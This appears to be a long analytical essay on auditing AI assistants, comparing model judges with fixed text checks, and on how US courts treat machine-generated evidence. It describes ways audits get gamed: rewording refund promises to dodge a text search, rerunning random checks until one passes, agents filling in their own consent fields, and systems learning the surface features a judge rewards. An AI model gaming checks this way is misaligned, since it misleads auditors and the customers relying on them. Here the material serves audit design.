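The correction shows the shop's auditor that about 41 more transcripts contain violations than the text search flagged, but not which ones. For single cases, the number of wrong verdicts matters:

| | Text search | Model judge, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 9 | 27 |
| Wrong verdicts, of 1,000 | 59 | 37 |

The judge makes fewer mistakes than the text search but more false accusations. If a false accusation is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a missed violation, the text search does less harm overall.

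If a person reads every flagged transcript and is always right, 59 readings remove the text search's false alarms but leave 50 violations undetected. The judge requires 117 readings and leaves 10 undetected. The judge is then the better choice unless the extra 58 readings are too much work.

Human review matters even more for rare violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a case where one item in 1,000 breaks a rule. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false.

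### What majority voting does to errors

A majority vote over repeated runs makes single verdicts more stable, but whether it also makes them more accurate depends on the transcript. If the judge is right with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the majority of 11 votes is right with probability

the sum, for k = 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k).

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 11 votes are right. The result for different numbers of votes is:

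| Votes | Judge right 80% of the time on this transcript | Judge right 40% of the time on this transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% |
| 51 | Over 99.9% | 7% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments favours the judge's most common verdict on each transcript, which reduces random errors but reinforces bias. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on eight of ten transcripts and 40% of the time on the other two. A single vote is right 72% of the time on average, and a majority of 11 votes is right 84% of the time. With still more votes, accuracy falls towards 80%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the two difficult transcripts.

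Extra votes improve real judges less than a calculation based on average accuracy and independent errors would predict. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to five for their smallest judge, its accuracy on their tricky pairs rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Its errors were so strongly correlated that the extra votes added almost no information.

Using judges from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the judges averaged 71%.

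Hossain and colleagues summarise shared errors with an effective number of judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation).

The three judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56 on the first set, so they counted as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models, each run with two prompts, produced ten sets of verdicts that counted as about 3.5 independent judges. The effective number of judges describes how much averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how good the judges are and which errors they share.

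The votes may still help an auditor decide where to use human reviewers. If a judge's votes split 6–5, a person should probably read the transcript. But a judge can make the same error in every vote, so people should also check some of the unanimous cases.

### Reporting a result that another auditor can reproduce

There is no settled format for reporting such results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. For the shop, a usable report might contain the following:

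| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate and interval | 10% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 7.2–12.8%, from PPI++ |
| Judge | Dated model version, exact prompt and settings |
| Runs | One verdict per transcript |
| Calibration sample | 200 transcripts drawn at random; the judge flagged 18 of 20 violations and 5 of 180 harmless cases |
| Unclear verdicts | A person decided any case where the judge's answer was ambiguous or unreadable |

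If the auditor uses 11 votes, the report needs to state how they are combined and how correlated their errors are. The auditor must also use the same 11-vote procedure on the calibration sample, because voting changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Running a judge eleven times on each of 1,000 transcripts does not produce 11,000 independent observations, and treating the votes as independent can make an interval look narrower than it should. Hossain and colleagues compared a statistical test that counts every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that counts each pair of answers once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

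An audit should report unreadable verdicts separately because software often assigns them a default. In an experiment where two judges debated each pair of answers, Yang and colleagues' program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't record how often this happened. Some debates seemed to improve accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from the default.

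The report should also explain what happens when the interval includes the pass mark. If the shop tolerates promises in up to 8% of conversations, an interval of 7.2–12.8% proves neither compliance nor a breach. The shop and the auditor should agree beforehand whether the assistant passes unless the auditor proves a breach, or fails unless the shop proves compliance.

A second auditor who has the raw counts can recalculate the interval without running the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes its method in enough detail to follow. It used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, the model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, varied the sensitivity and specificity according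 to the sizes of the labelled samples, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, repeating all three steps 10,000 times. Another researcher with the data should get almost the same interval from this procedure, even with different random draws.

A stronger test is to run a different judge. Suppose the second auditor's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 12.5% of the shop's 1,000 transcripts on average, which the correction converts to (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10. The second auditor has reproduced the 10% rate, even though the two judges disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 transcripts if their errors are independent.

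Such agreement is less informative when the intervals are wide. If each auditor labels a new random sample of 200 transcripts and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, their estimates could easily differ by 6 percentage points by chance. Sharing one labelled sample would bring the estimates closer together, but any mistakes in the labels would then affect both. A second auditor who suspects that the first auditor's labellers misunderstood the refund rule needs to have new people label the transcripts.

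## Should an audit result have to be replayable?

A model judge may make fewer mistakes than a text search and still be a poor choice if nobody can confirm its verdicts. This is the main argument for preferring fixed checks, and it has four steps:

1. Someone who doesn't trust the auditor must be able to check the audit.
2. Checking the audit means running it again and getting the same result.
3. Model judges cannot guarantee the same result.
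4. Audits should therefore use fixed checks wherever they can.

Outsiders need a way to check an audit result, because the company under audit often pays the auditor, while its customers and competitors have no say in who does the work. P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten, who calls a public algorithm accountable if a sceptical outsider can confirm afterwards that a particular output was correct. The company also needs a way to check the audit result, because it can't contest the result without some way to show that it is wrong.

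Rerunning an audit is an attractive way to check it because it takes neither trust nor much expertise. Replayable results also support equal treatment. Suppose two shops submit identical transcripts to a judge that finds a violation in 60% of runs. The probability that one shop passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The shop that fails can't tell whether to fix its assistant or ask for another run.

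Model judges' verdicts on the same input vary between runs, even at temperature 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out a further advantage of fixed checks, which is that a model can't pass a unit test by being persuasive.

### The replay demand in banking

In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Khatchadourian of IBM develops this argument for banks that use AI agents, language models that act by calling tools such as a sanctions search. Khatchadourian imagines an examiner who picks several past decisions and asks the bank to run them again. The examiner expects every decision to match, whereas software developers often count a system as successful if at least one of several attempts works. Even if each of 20 decisions independently has a 95% chance of matching, the chance that all of them match is only 0.95^20, or about 36%.

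Khatchadourian also wanted to check whether an agent's stated reasons came from the evidence it had retrieved. The framework allows a model judge, but Khatchadourian reports no results that use one, reasoning that it would reintroduce the variation the audit is supposed to detect. Instead, a fixed rule accepts a claim if enough of its words overlap with a piece of evidence and the important names and numbers match. The rule agreed with human reviewers on 89 of 100 examples. Khatchadourian acknowledges that it can miss a reversal of cause and effect. For example, "the rate hike caused inflation" contains the same words as "inflation caused the rate hike."

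The main experiment consisted of 4,705 runs at temperature 0, covering seven models and three financial tasks with 50 cases each. In one task, the agent had to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction. Khatchadourian measured determinism as the share of cases in which every run gave the same decision, and accuracy as the share in which the most common decision matched a reference label.

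On the suspicious transactions, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B was perfectly deterministic but only 38% accurate. It chose "investigate" for 76% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 was 72% deterministic and 69% accurate. The correct answer was "dismiss" in 25 of the 50 cases. A program that dismissed every case would therefore have been perfectly deterministic and, at 50%, more accurate than five of the seven models.

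Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between determinism and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31. Khatchadourian concludes that auditors need to measure both, since neither predicted the other. But the interval is too wide to show that they are unrelated, because it ranges from a substantial trade-off, in which more deterministic agents tend to be less accurate, to a modest tendency in the opposite direction.

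Khatchadourian calculates that the study had only a 7.7% chance of detecting a correlation about as weak as the one observed, and would have needed 611 combinations for an 80% chance. By the standard formula, about 85 combinations would give the same 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The 21 combinations are also not independent, because most of the models appear in several of them. Two of the combinations are based on only two cases each.

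The study measured the agents under audit, not the judges that might assess them, so it supports the argument for fixed checks only by analogy. Replacing a model judge with a text search would not help an examiner who wants an agent to make the same decision again, because that depends on the agent.

Khatchadourian goes further and argues that accuracy figures are not trustworthy until an agent is highly deterministic. This is reasonable for a single decision but not for average accuracy. If an agent is right 75% of the time, running it once on each of 400 randomly chosen cases will measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, whether or not its answers would change on a second run. Khatchadourian doesn't recommend using agents that are 30% accurate, and warns that a consistent error may be worse than an inconsistent one if nobody reviews it.

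The regulatory basis for requiring replay has also weakened. Khatchadourian cites, among other sources, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve replaced in April 2026 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI. For the models it covers, it describes validation as including a comparison of their outputs with real-world outcomes.

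### Checking without rerunning

If an audit counted only when someone could rerun it exactly, few audits by people would count. The software maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench patches rejected some that their own projects had already merged, and a reviewer cannot return to the state of mind in which she first read a record. One reply is that we should expect more of machines because, as a blog post from the London School of Economics argues, people can inspect a computer's decisions in ways that they cannot inspect a human's. But that is a reason to use every available form of inspection, and replay is only one of them.

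A sceptic can also read the transcript. If the auditor reports that the shop's assistant promised a refund in a particular conversation, the shop can check that conversation. This tests whether the verdict is right, whereas rerunning the text search tests only whether the auditor reported the search's output honestly.

A sceptic can check a large audit without reading every transcript by comparing a random sample with the judge's verdicts. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of machine-learning papers, validated its model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every run with a rubric that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Three people then divided the 396 runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts on whether an agent had succeeded matched theirs with an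 F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the people agreed with and the share of the people's positive verdicts that the judge also gave, and a perfect score is 1. Because only one person graded each run, the study can't show how closely people would have agreed with one another.

A second auditor who reruns a judge also needs to know how much variation to expect. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing judges, runs each item several times before changing anything, and records the usual verdict and the rate of disagreement. If the judge normally repeats 97% of its verdicts and a new run matches only 85%, the second auditor has good reason to suspect that chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

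Statistical agreement of this kind is enough for a violation rate. It is less satisfactory for a company that loses a contract over one verdict, because a judge that is usually right may still have been wrong this time. In that case, a person should read the transcript and decide.

### A frozen judge

Auditors who run a model judge themselves can often make its output deterministic, so the claim that model judges can't guarantee the same result is also too strong. But determinism may not give these auditors what they want.

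Suppose a judge is biased towards apologies and clears any reply that opens with one, even if a refund promise follows. Its verdicts on other replies vary somewhat between runs. The auditor freezes the judge by saving its weights, fixing the seed and using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Every replay then matches, but the judge still clears every refund promise that follows an apology. For the other replies, freezing selects one of many possible sets of verdicts and repeats it every time, without making those verdicts more likely to be right.

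The same is true of the shop's original judge, which made an average of 37 wrong verdicts in 1,000 transcripts. Freezing it with an arbitrary seed would still give 37 on average, though the count for any one seed would typically be between 31 and 43.

Freezing the judge makes its audit replayable without correcting any of its errors, so replay alone does not make an audit trustworthy. Anyone who still prefers the text search to the frozen judge needs another reason, and the best is that people can read the search rule and work out what it will miss, which nobody can do with billions of weights. This is an argument for rules that people can understand, so it would not favour a deterministic program too complicated to follow.

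Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found evidence that the consistency of a model's answers reveals little about whether a question is factual or requires judgement. A model extracted each fact five times from records of an AI agent's actions so that code could apply a rule to the facts. The model was perfectly consistent on 9 of the rule's 13 factual conditions and on 5 of the 7 that required judgement, such as whether the agent had given advice about restructuring a debt. Twenty conditions is a small sample, but an auditor who used consistency to decide which verdicts needed no human review would have missed most of the judgement calls.

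Freezing a judge does help against dishonesty, because an auditor can't invent a verdict that others can replay. This protection is much weaker if the auditor could try many seeds first and keep the one that gives the most convenient verdict.

### Gaming a fixed check and rerunning a random one

A company that knows the exact rule of a fixed check can work around it. The shop could instruct its assistant to write "the money will be back in your account" and never "we will refund you". The text search would then miss every promise, and its flagged rate would fall from 5.9% to 0.9%, with only false alarms remaining. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give a violation rate of about zero, although the assistant was promising as many refunds as before.

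The auditor can make this harder by keeping the list of phrases secret until the audit is over. Publishing a hash of the list beforehand would let others confirm later that the auditor hadn't changed it. But once the auditor reveals the list, the shop can avoid those phrases next year. Rewording is less effective against a judge that understands meaning, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a system which repeatedly revises its work to satisfy a judge may learn to imitate the surface features the judge rewards.

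Cheating a random check can be as simple as running it until it passes. If a system fails 80% of independent runs, the probability that it passes at least once in five is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

If a system succeeds on 20% of runs and the runs are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. A company that published only a successful run could describe it truthfully and still mislead readers. If the auditor required five successes in five runs, the same system would have a 0.2^5 chance of passing, or about 0.03%.

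Rerunning a judge on the same stored transcripts helps a cheat less than these figures suggest, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. But the company can also generate new conversations, and a fixed check does not protect against that. On 1,000 new conversations, the shop's text search flags 59 on average, with a standard deviation of 7 or 8. If the limit for passing is 50 flags, the shop has about a one in eight chance of passing on each attempt and a roughly even chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

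The remedy is to decide the number of runs, and how to combine their results, before the first run. The auditor should also keep every run, including those that crashed or were stopped early, and give the plan to a third party so that nobody can rewrite it later. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of model judges, labels each experiment according to whether the researchers had committed to it beforehand or added it as exploration.

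A plan can still fail to anticipate the result. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) had committed to presenting one model's change in rank as a central finding only if a model judge supported it, but hadn't specified which of two reasonable ways of using the judge counted. The change held when the judge's verdicts were combined with the original strict scoring, but the verdicts alone put the model joint seventh of twelve.

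### Committing to a random seed

An auditor who chooses the seed can also try thousands in private and report only the best. Felten's solution to a similar problem at an airport appears in Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012). Travellers should not be able to predict who will be searched, and officials should not be able to pick on anyone:

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the security agency chooses a secret random number, R, and publishes a commitment to it.
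2. Officials roll dice in public to produce a second number, S.
3. The agency adds the two numbers to get the key for the day.
4. A formula uses the key and each traveller's name to decide whether to search that traveller.
5. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R, and anyone can recompute the decisions.

A commitment hides the secret number R, but the agency can't change R without others noticing. A hash of R can serve as the commitment if R is long and random enough that nobody can guess it. Rolling the dice in public prevents the agency from choosing the key, and keeping R secret prevents travellers from working it out.

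An auditor could commit to R before the company submits its system and hold the public draw afterward. The resulting key could select the test messages, choose the transcripts for people to read and set the judge's seed. Ordinary code can do the first two, so they don't depend on the company that provides the judge. The judge's seed can't always be set; Khatchadourian, for instance, could not set one on Anthropic's service.

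The auditor could still refuse to reveal R after an unwelcome result, or reorder the transcripts so that each receives a different random number. The plan should therefore fix the order and treat an unopened commitment as a failed audit.

A random procedure can still be accountable in Felten's sense. *Accountable Algorithms*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes an airport that searches everyone on a secret list and a random 5% of other travellers. With suitable cryptography, travellers could confirm that the airport had treated them correctly without learning whether they were on the list. A sceptic can therefore check a random procedure if its designers planned for this from the start.

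### Code for facts and judges for meaning

Audits should use fixed checks where those checks answer the auditor's question. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a coded check with a model judge on 120 tasks in which AI agents operated software. The coded check matched human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge matched them on 95. The code could inspect each application's final state directly, whereas the judge relied on screenshots and the agent's record of its steps, so part of the gap comes from the difference in evidence.

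Text matching did much worse in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), where the task was to identify which answer a model had committed to in its writing. The researchers tested the text matcher on 32 difficult cases and made six general repairs to its rules, but it still made errors in 62.5% of 32 new cases. They had decided beforehand to reject it if the error rate exceeded 15%. A model judge with a fixed rubric was right on 62 of 64 cases, and its labels were identical in all eight repeat tests. The judge was clearly the better choice for this task, although eight tests are too few to establish repeatability, since a judge that changed one label in ten would pass them all 43% of the time.

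Even a question of recorded fact can require some interpretation. *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for testing medical AI, moved 44 criteria from a judge to code. A fault in the simulator meant that a correct order for blood could return an error. The judge gave the agent credit for placing the order, but code that required a completed order would have failed the agent. An early version of the code made the opposite mistake and accepted any matching order, even when the agent had caused the error. A direct check found that the simulator's fault had affected only one trial.

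Several recent benchmarks combine the two methods:

| Benchmark | What code decides | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| TimeWarp, for web agents | Most goals | Two subjective goals |
| CLASHarness, for agents that share a computer | 34.9% of 3,284 checks | The other 65.1%, by majority of three runs |
| ShopGym, for shopping agents | Whether the agent ended the session itself | Whether it completed the task |

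In *TimeWarp* (2026), the code and the judge agreed 99.87% of the time, so using code for most goals made almost no difference to the results. *CLASHarness* (2026) relies on judges for most of its checks, but the failures it emphasises come from code alone, so a sceptic can replay those findings without the judge. In *ShopGym* (2026), a run that reaches its time or step limit fails even if the judge would pass it. This stops the judge from crediting a run in which the right product is on the screen but the agent never put it in the basket.

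### Rules on the boundary

The mixed design requires someone to decide which questions code can settle and which need judgement. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, recommends making that boundary explicit. Many rules contain both kinds of question. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the auditor left the whole rule to code, any disclosure that mentioned a conflict and met the deadline might pass.

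Rhodes used four language models to sort 832 such conditions into those that code could settle and those that needed judgement. Their classifications agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and the guidance of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones code could settle, and Llama 3.1 70B classified 145 that way.

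Across 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit, all four models chose code too often. One rule forbids the agent to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. Code can easily look up the field, but the agent fills it in itself, so the lookup would show only what the agent recorded.

More detailed instructions made the models agree on another 71 of the regulatory conditions, but their shared answer was right for only 57.7% of them. Choosing code every time would have been right for 74.6%. A language model assigned the reference labels used to calculate these accuracy figures. Measuring how often the models disagreed doesn't require those labels, and the level of disagreement was similar on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. The four models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added chose code even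 more often.

Rhodes studied software that has to sort rules continuously without human help. An annual auditor has an easier task and can sort the rules by hand, publish the result and let the company object before the audit starts. But difficult cases are common. The models disagreed on 65% of the conditions from the EU AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

Rhodes proposes writing the code first and then testing whether it should replace the judge. The code must read only fields that the agent can't alter, and its result must change when the relevant facts change but stay the same when only the record's wording changes. Of the 73 conditions in the credit agent's rules, 20 passed these tests, and 3 of those 20 still needed judgement.

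## What courts require of machine-made evidence

Suppose the shop bought its assistant from a supplier whose contract allows refund promises in at most 8% of conversations. The auditor estimates the rate at 10%, and the shop sues. Audit findings could also reach a court if a state sought a penalty from a developer that ignored its own safety plan, a rejected applicant used a hiring tool's impact ratio in a discrimination claim, or a company that failed an audit sued the auditor. In each case, the other side can try to have the finding excluded from evidence before anyone considers what it proves.

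In an American court, the shop would normally call the auditor as an expert witness, someone who may give opinions because of specialised knowledge. The written report may not be enough by itself, because courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. As a witness, the auditor has to explain how the check works and answer the other side's questions. Before the auditor can give that evidence, the judge decides whether the method is good enough to use in court. American courts have two main tests for this.

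### General acceptance and reliable methods

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify about a lie-detection test based on blood pressure. The court rejected the testimony because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Washington state and Illinois still use versions of the general-acceptance standard, so it would probably apply if someone challenged one of the new Illinois audits in state court.

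Under the general acceptance test, courts rely on specialists to have considered both repeatability and accuracy, instead of measuring either directly. Researchers widely use models as judges, but they might not accept one uncorrected verdict as proof that a company broke a rule. A violation rate adjusted with the Rogan–Gladen correction might be easier for an auditor to defend, because epidemiologists have used that correction for decades.

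The federal courts have used a different test since 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Under *Daubert*, the judge examines the method directly and may consider several factors, none of which is decisive. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party that calls the expert to show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

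The factors bear on repeatability and accuracy in different ways:

| What the judge considers | Bearing on repeatability | Bearing on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone has tested the method | Repeated runs show how much the results vary | Cases with known answers show how often the results are right |
| Peer review and publication | Indirect | Indirect |
| Known or potential error rate | Random variation adds to the errors | Direct |
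| Standards that control how the method operates | Direct, since fixed instructions and settings reduce variation | Indirect |
| General acceptance | Indirect | Indirect |
| Sufficient facts or data | More runs average out random variation | The labelled sample must be large enough and resemble the case |
| Reliable application to the case | The auditor must have followed the stated procedure | The method must suit the material |

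None of these factors requires bitwise determinism. In a footnote to *Daubert*, Justice Harry Blackmun distinguished what scientists call validity, whether a method shows what it is supposed to show, from what they call reliability, whether it gives consistent results. For scientific evidence, he wrote, "evidentiary reliability will be based upon scientific validity". A lawyer who calls an audit check reliable in this legal sense is therefore mainly claiming that it measures the right thing.

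The shop's text search would pass any test of consistency, but its expert would have to admit that it misses half the violations. The model judge's expert would have to concede that some verdicts change between runs, which matters under *Daubert* because the changes cause errors. If the judge finds a violation in 60% of runs on one transcript, it can be right about that transcript at most 60% of the time.

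### Three answers from Copilot

In a dispute over a family trust, a New York judge took a much stricter view of variation. Schopf (2024), in *In re Weber*, had to decide whether a trustee had mismanaged the trust by keeping a house in the Bahamas. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned by selling the house and investing the money in a fund. He used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations.

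Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in that fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. He put the same question to it on three of the court's computers:

| Computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | A little more than $951,000 |

Copilot's answers differed by about 0.3%. Schopf accepted that the difference was small, but he thought the fact that they varied at all called Copilot's reliability and accuracy into question.

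Applied as a general rule, that would exclude much ordinary evidence. Two surveyors who measure the same field will get slightly different areas, and a court can still use either figure if the difference is too small to affect the dispute. The question put to Copilot also has a correct answer, which anyone could calculate from the fund's past returns. The opinion does not give that answer, so the experiment left Copilot's accuracy unknown.

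Schopf had stronger reasons to distrust the evidence. Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, so nobody could rerun his check or judge whether he had asked the right question. He also could not name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. He said that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but he could not name a publication that supported this.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. The reply included a recommendation that experts verify its answers, and he took this as evidence that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision. But a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of its error rate.

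Ranson's evidence had already failed for reasons unrelated to AI. His calculation started at the end of 2004, but the trust did not own the house until 2008. Copilot's figures imply growth of about 8.6% a year, and at that rate three extra years would change the final value by more than a fifth. He had also left out various taxes and fees, and skipped, because it cost too much, the analysis he called the industry standard.

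The ruling is narrower than Schopf's remark about variation. Lawyers must disclose that an AI system generated their evidence, and the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, where the judge decides whether the method is generally accepted. Schopf contrasted Copilot with DNA-analysis software that New York's highest court had accepted after experts explained its formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles, whereas Ranson had offered nothing comparable. *Weber* is also a trial-level decision, so other judges need not follow it.

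The practical lesson of *Weber* for auditors is to save the prompt and the output and to measure the AI judge's error rate before a dispute begins. Using a fixed check might not avoid a hearing, because Schopf defined AI to include any "computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence and made no exception for programs that always give the same answer.

### An enhanced video in a murder trial

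Earlier in 2024, in *Washington v. Puloka*, a judge in Washington state had excluded AI evidence after a full *Frye* hearing. The defendant, Joshua Puloka, was accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that they had enhanced with commercial AI software. The enhanced video looked sharper, and its frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals, but the prosecution's expert testified that the software had added and altered material.

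Judge Leroy McCullough found that specialists in forensic video had not peer-reviewed the method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. He was also concerned that the software's methods were opaque and that the jury might confuse its guess with what the camera had recorded.

Reproducibility therefore mattered in *Puloka*, but there it meant that other specialists could carry out and examine the method. Bitwise determinism would not have answered McCullough's objection, because software that produced identical pixels on every run would still have added details to the video.

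### Variation as information

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta reached almost the opposite conclusion from Schopf, although on a different question. In the case before him, a man had robbed a shop cashier at gunpoint. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber has "physically restrained" someone. *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024) upheld the longer sentence because earlier decisions bound the court. Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, known as a concurrence, about what the phrase ordinarily means.

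Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" but not the phrase "physically restrained", so Newsom asked ChatGPT and Claude what it meant. When he asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer, which worried him because a printed dictionary does not change between readings. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, using a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

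The 30 answers varied in length, wording and examples, but they shared what Newsom called a "common core". All of them described restraint by bodily contact or by some object or barrier. Pointing a gun at someone would not fit that description. One of Newsom's clerks also asked an OpenAI model at temperature 0 and got much the same answer.

Newsom concluded that the variation might even be useful. If he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, he would expect their answers to differ in detail but share a core meaning. He argued that language models learn from many people's writing, so some variation in their answers may reflect variation in ordinary speech. He presented this as a small experiment, though, and recommended using the models alongside dictionaries and other traditional methods.

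The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism* rejects the comparison with a survey. It describes asking ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", a question from one of Newsom's earlier concurrences. ChatGPT gave 68 versions of yes, 18 of no and 14 of "could be". In another test, ChatGPT changed its answer from yes to no when it was told that its first answer was wrong and asked again.

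The critics argue that repeated answers from one model are the changing opinion of a single source, whereas a survey collects answers from many people. They are right that 68 yeses from the model do not mean that 68% of English speakers would say yes. The model's probability of choosing an answer depends on its training and settings as well as on how people use the words. At temperature 0, the same model might say yes every time, even though speakers would be no more unanimous. Someone would have to survey speakers to establish that the model's answers match theirs.

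Variation alone does not prove that the answers are subjective, as the critics claim it does. Two surveys of 100 people will rarely give the same percentages, yet both can still be good evidence of what the public thinks. In Newsom's experiment, the models could vary the wording of a definition without changing its substance, while the trampoline experiment required a decision on a borderline case. With a 68% chance of yes on each independent attempt, ten attempts would all give yes only about 2% of the time.

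Newsom's concurrence doesn't settle whether a court should admit a model judge's verdict. He used the models to help interpret a legal text, and neither side had offered the models' answers as evidence of a fact. A concurrence also doesn't bind other courts.

### The proposed federal rule

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by presenting a machine's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial-recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee, a group of judges, lawyers and officials chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposes changes to the federal evidence rules. It drafted a new Rule 707 to cover machine output offered without an expert.

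The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. If a person's testimony to the same conclusion would count as expert testimony, the party would have to meet Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice opposed. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

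Several of the five witnesses at a January hearing raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). The most common objection in the public comments was that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared that it would include location data and security footage, which courts routinely admit. The association also pointed out that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of an exempt instrument, is not a machine that generates anything (AAJ, 2026).

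Other critics thought the rule unnecessary or harmful. The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered such evidence, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the new rule redundant. Some commenters worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the wording would let in more unreliable evidence, contrary to the rule's purpose.

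The rule also had supporters. The American College of Trial Lawyers argues in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association considered the problem urgent, especially in criminal cases.

The committee responded by rewriting the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and to require advance notice to the other side. The new version also normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though the court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

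The explanatory note that accompanies the revised draft bears directly on audits. It lists several things for a judge to consider, including:

- whether the system's training data represent the relevant population
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited"
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system
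- whether the other side has enough information about how it works

Reproduction appears only as one half of one item, and the word "or" suggests that a good audit trail could replace it. The note gives explanation more weight. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result. But the party offering the evidence may overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. An auditor who can't explain a model judge's internal calculations could therefore rely on its measured sensitivity and specificity.

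The revised definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. It does not mention learning or randomness, so it would not necessarily exempt fixed checks, and a complicated scoring formula could easily fall within it.

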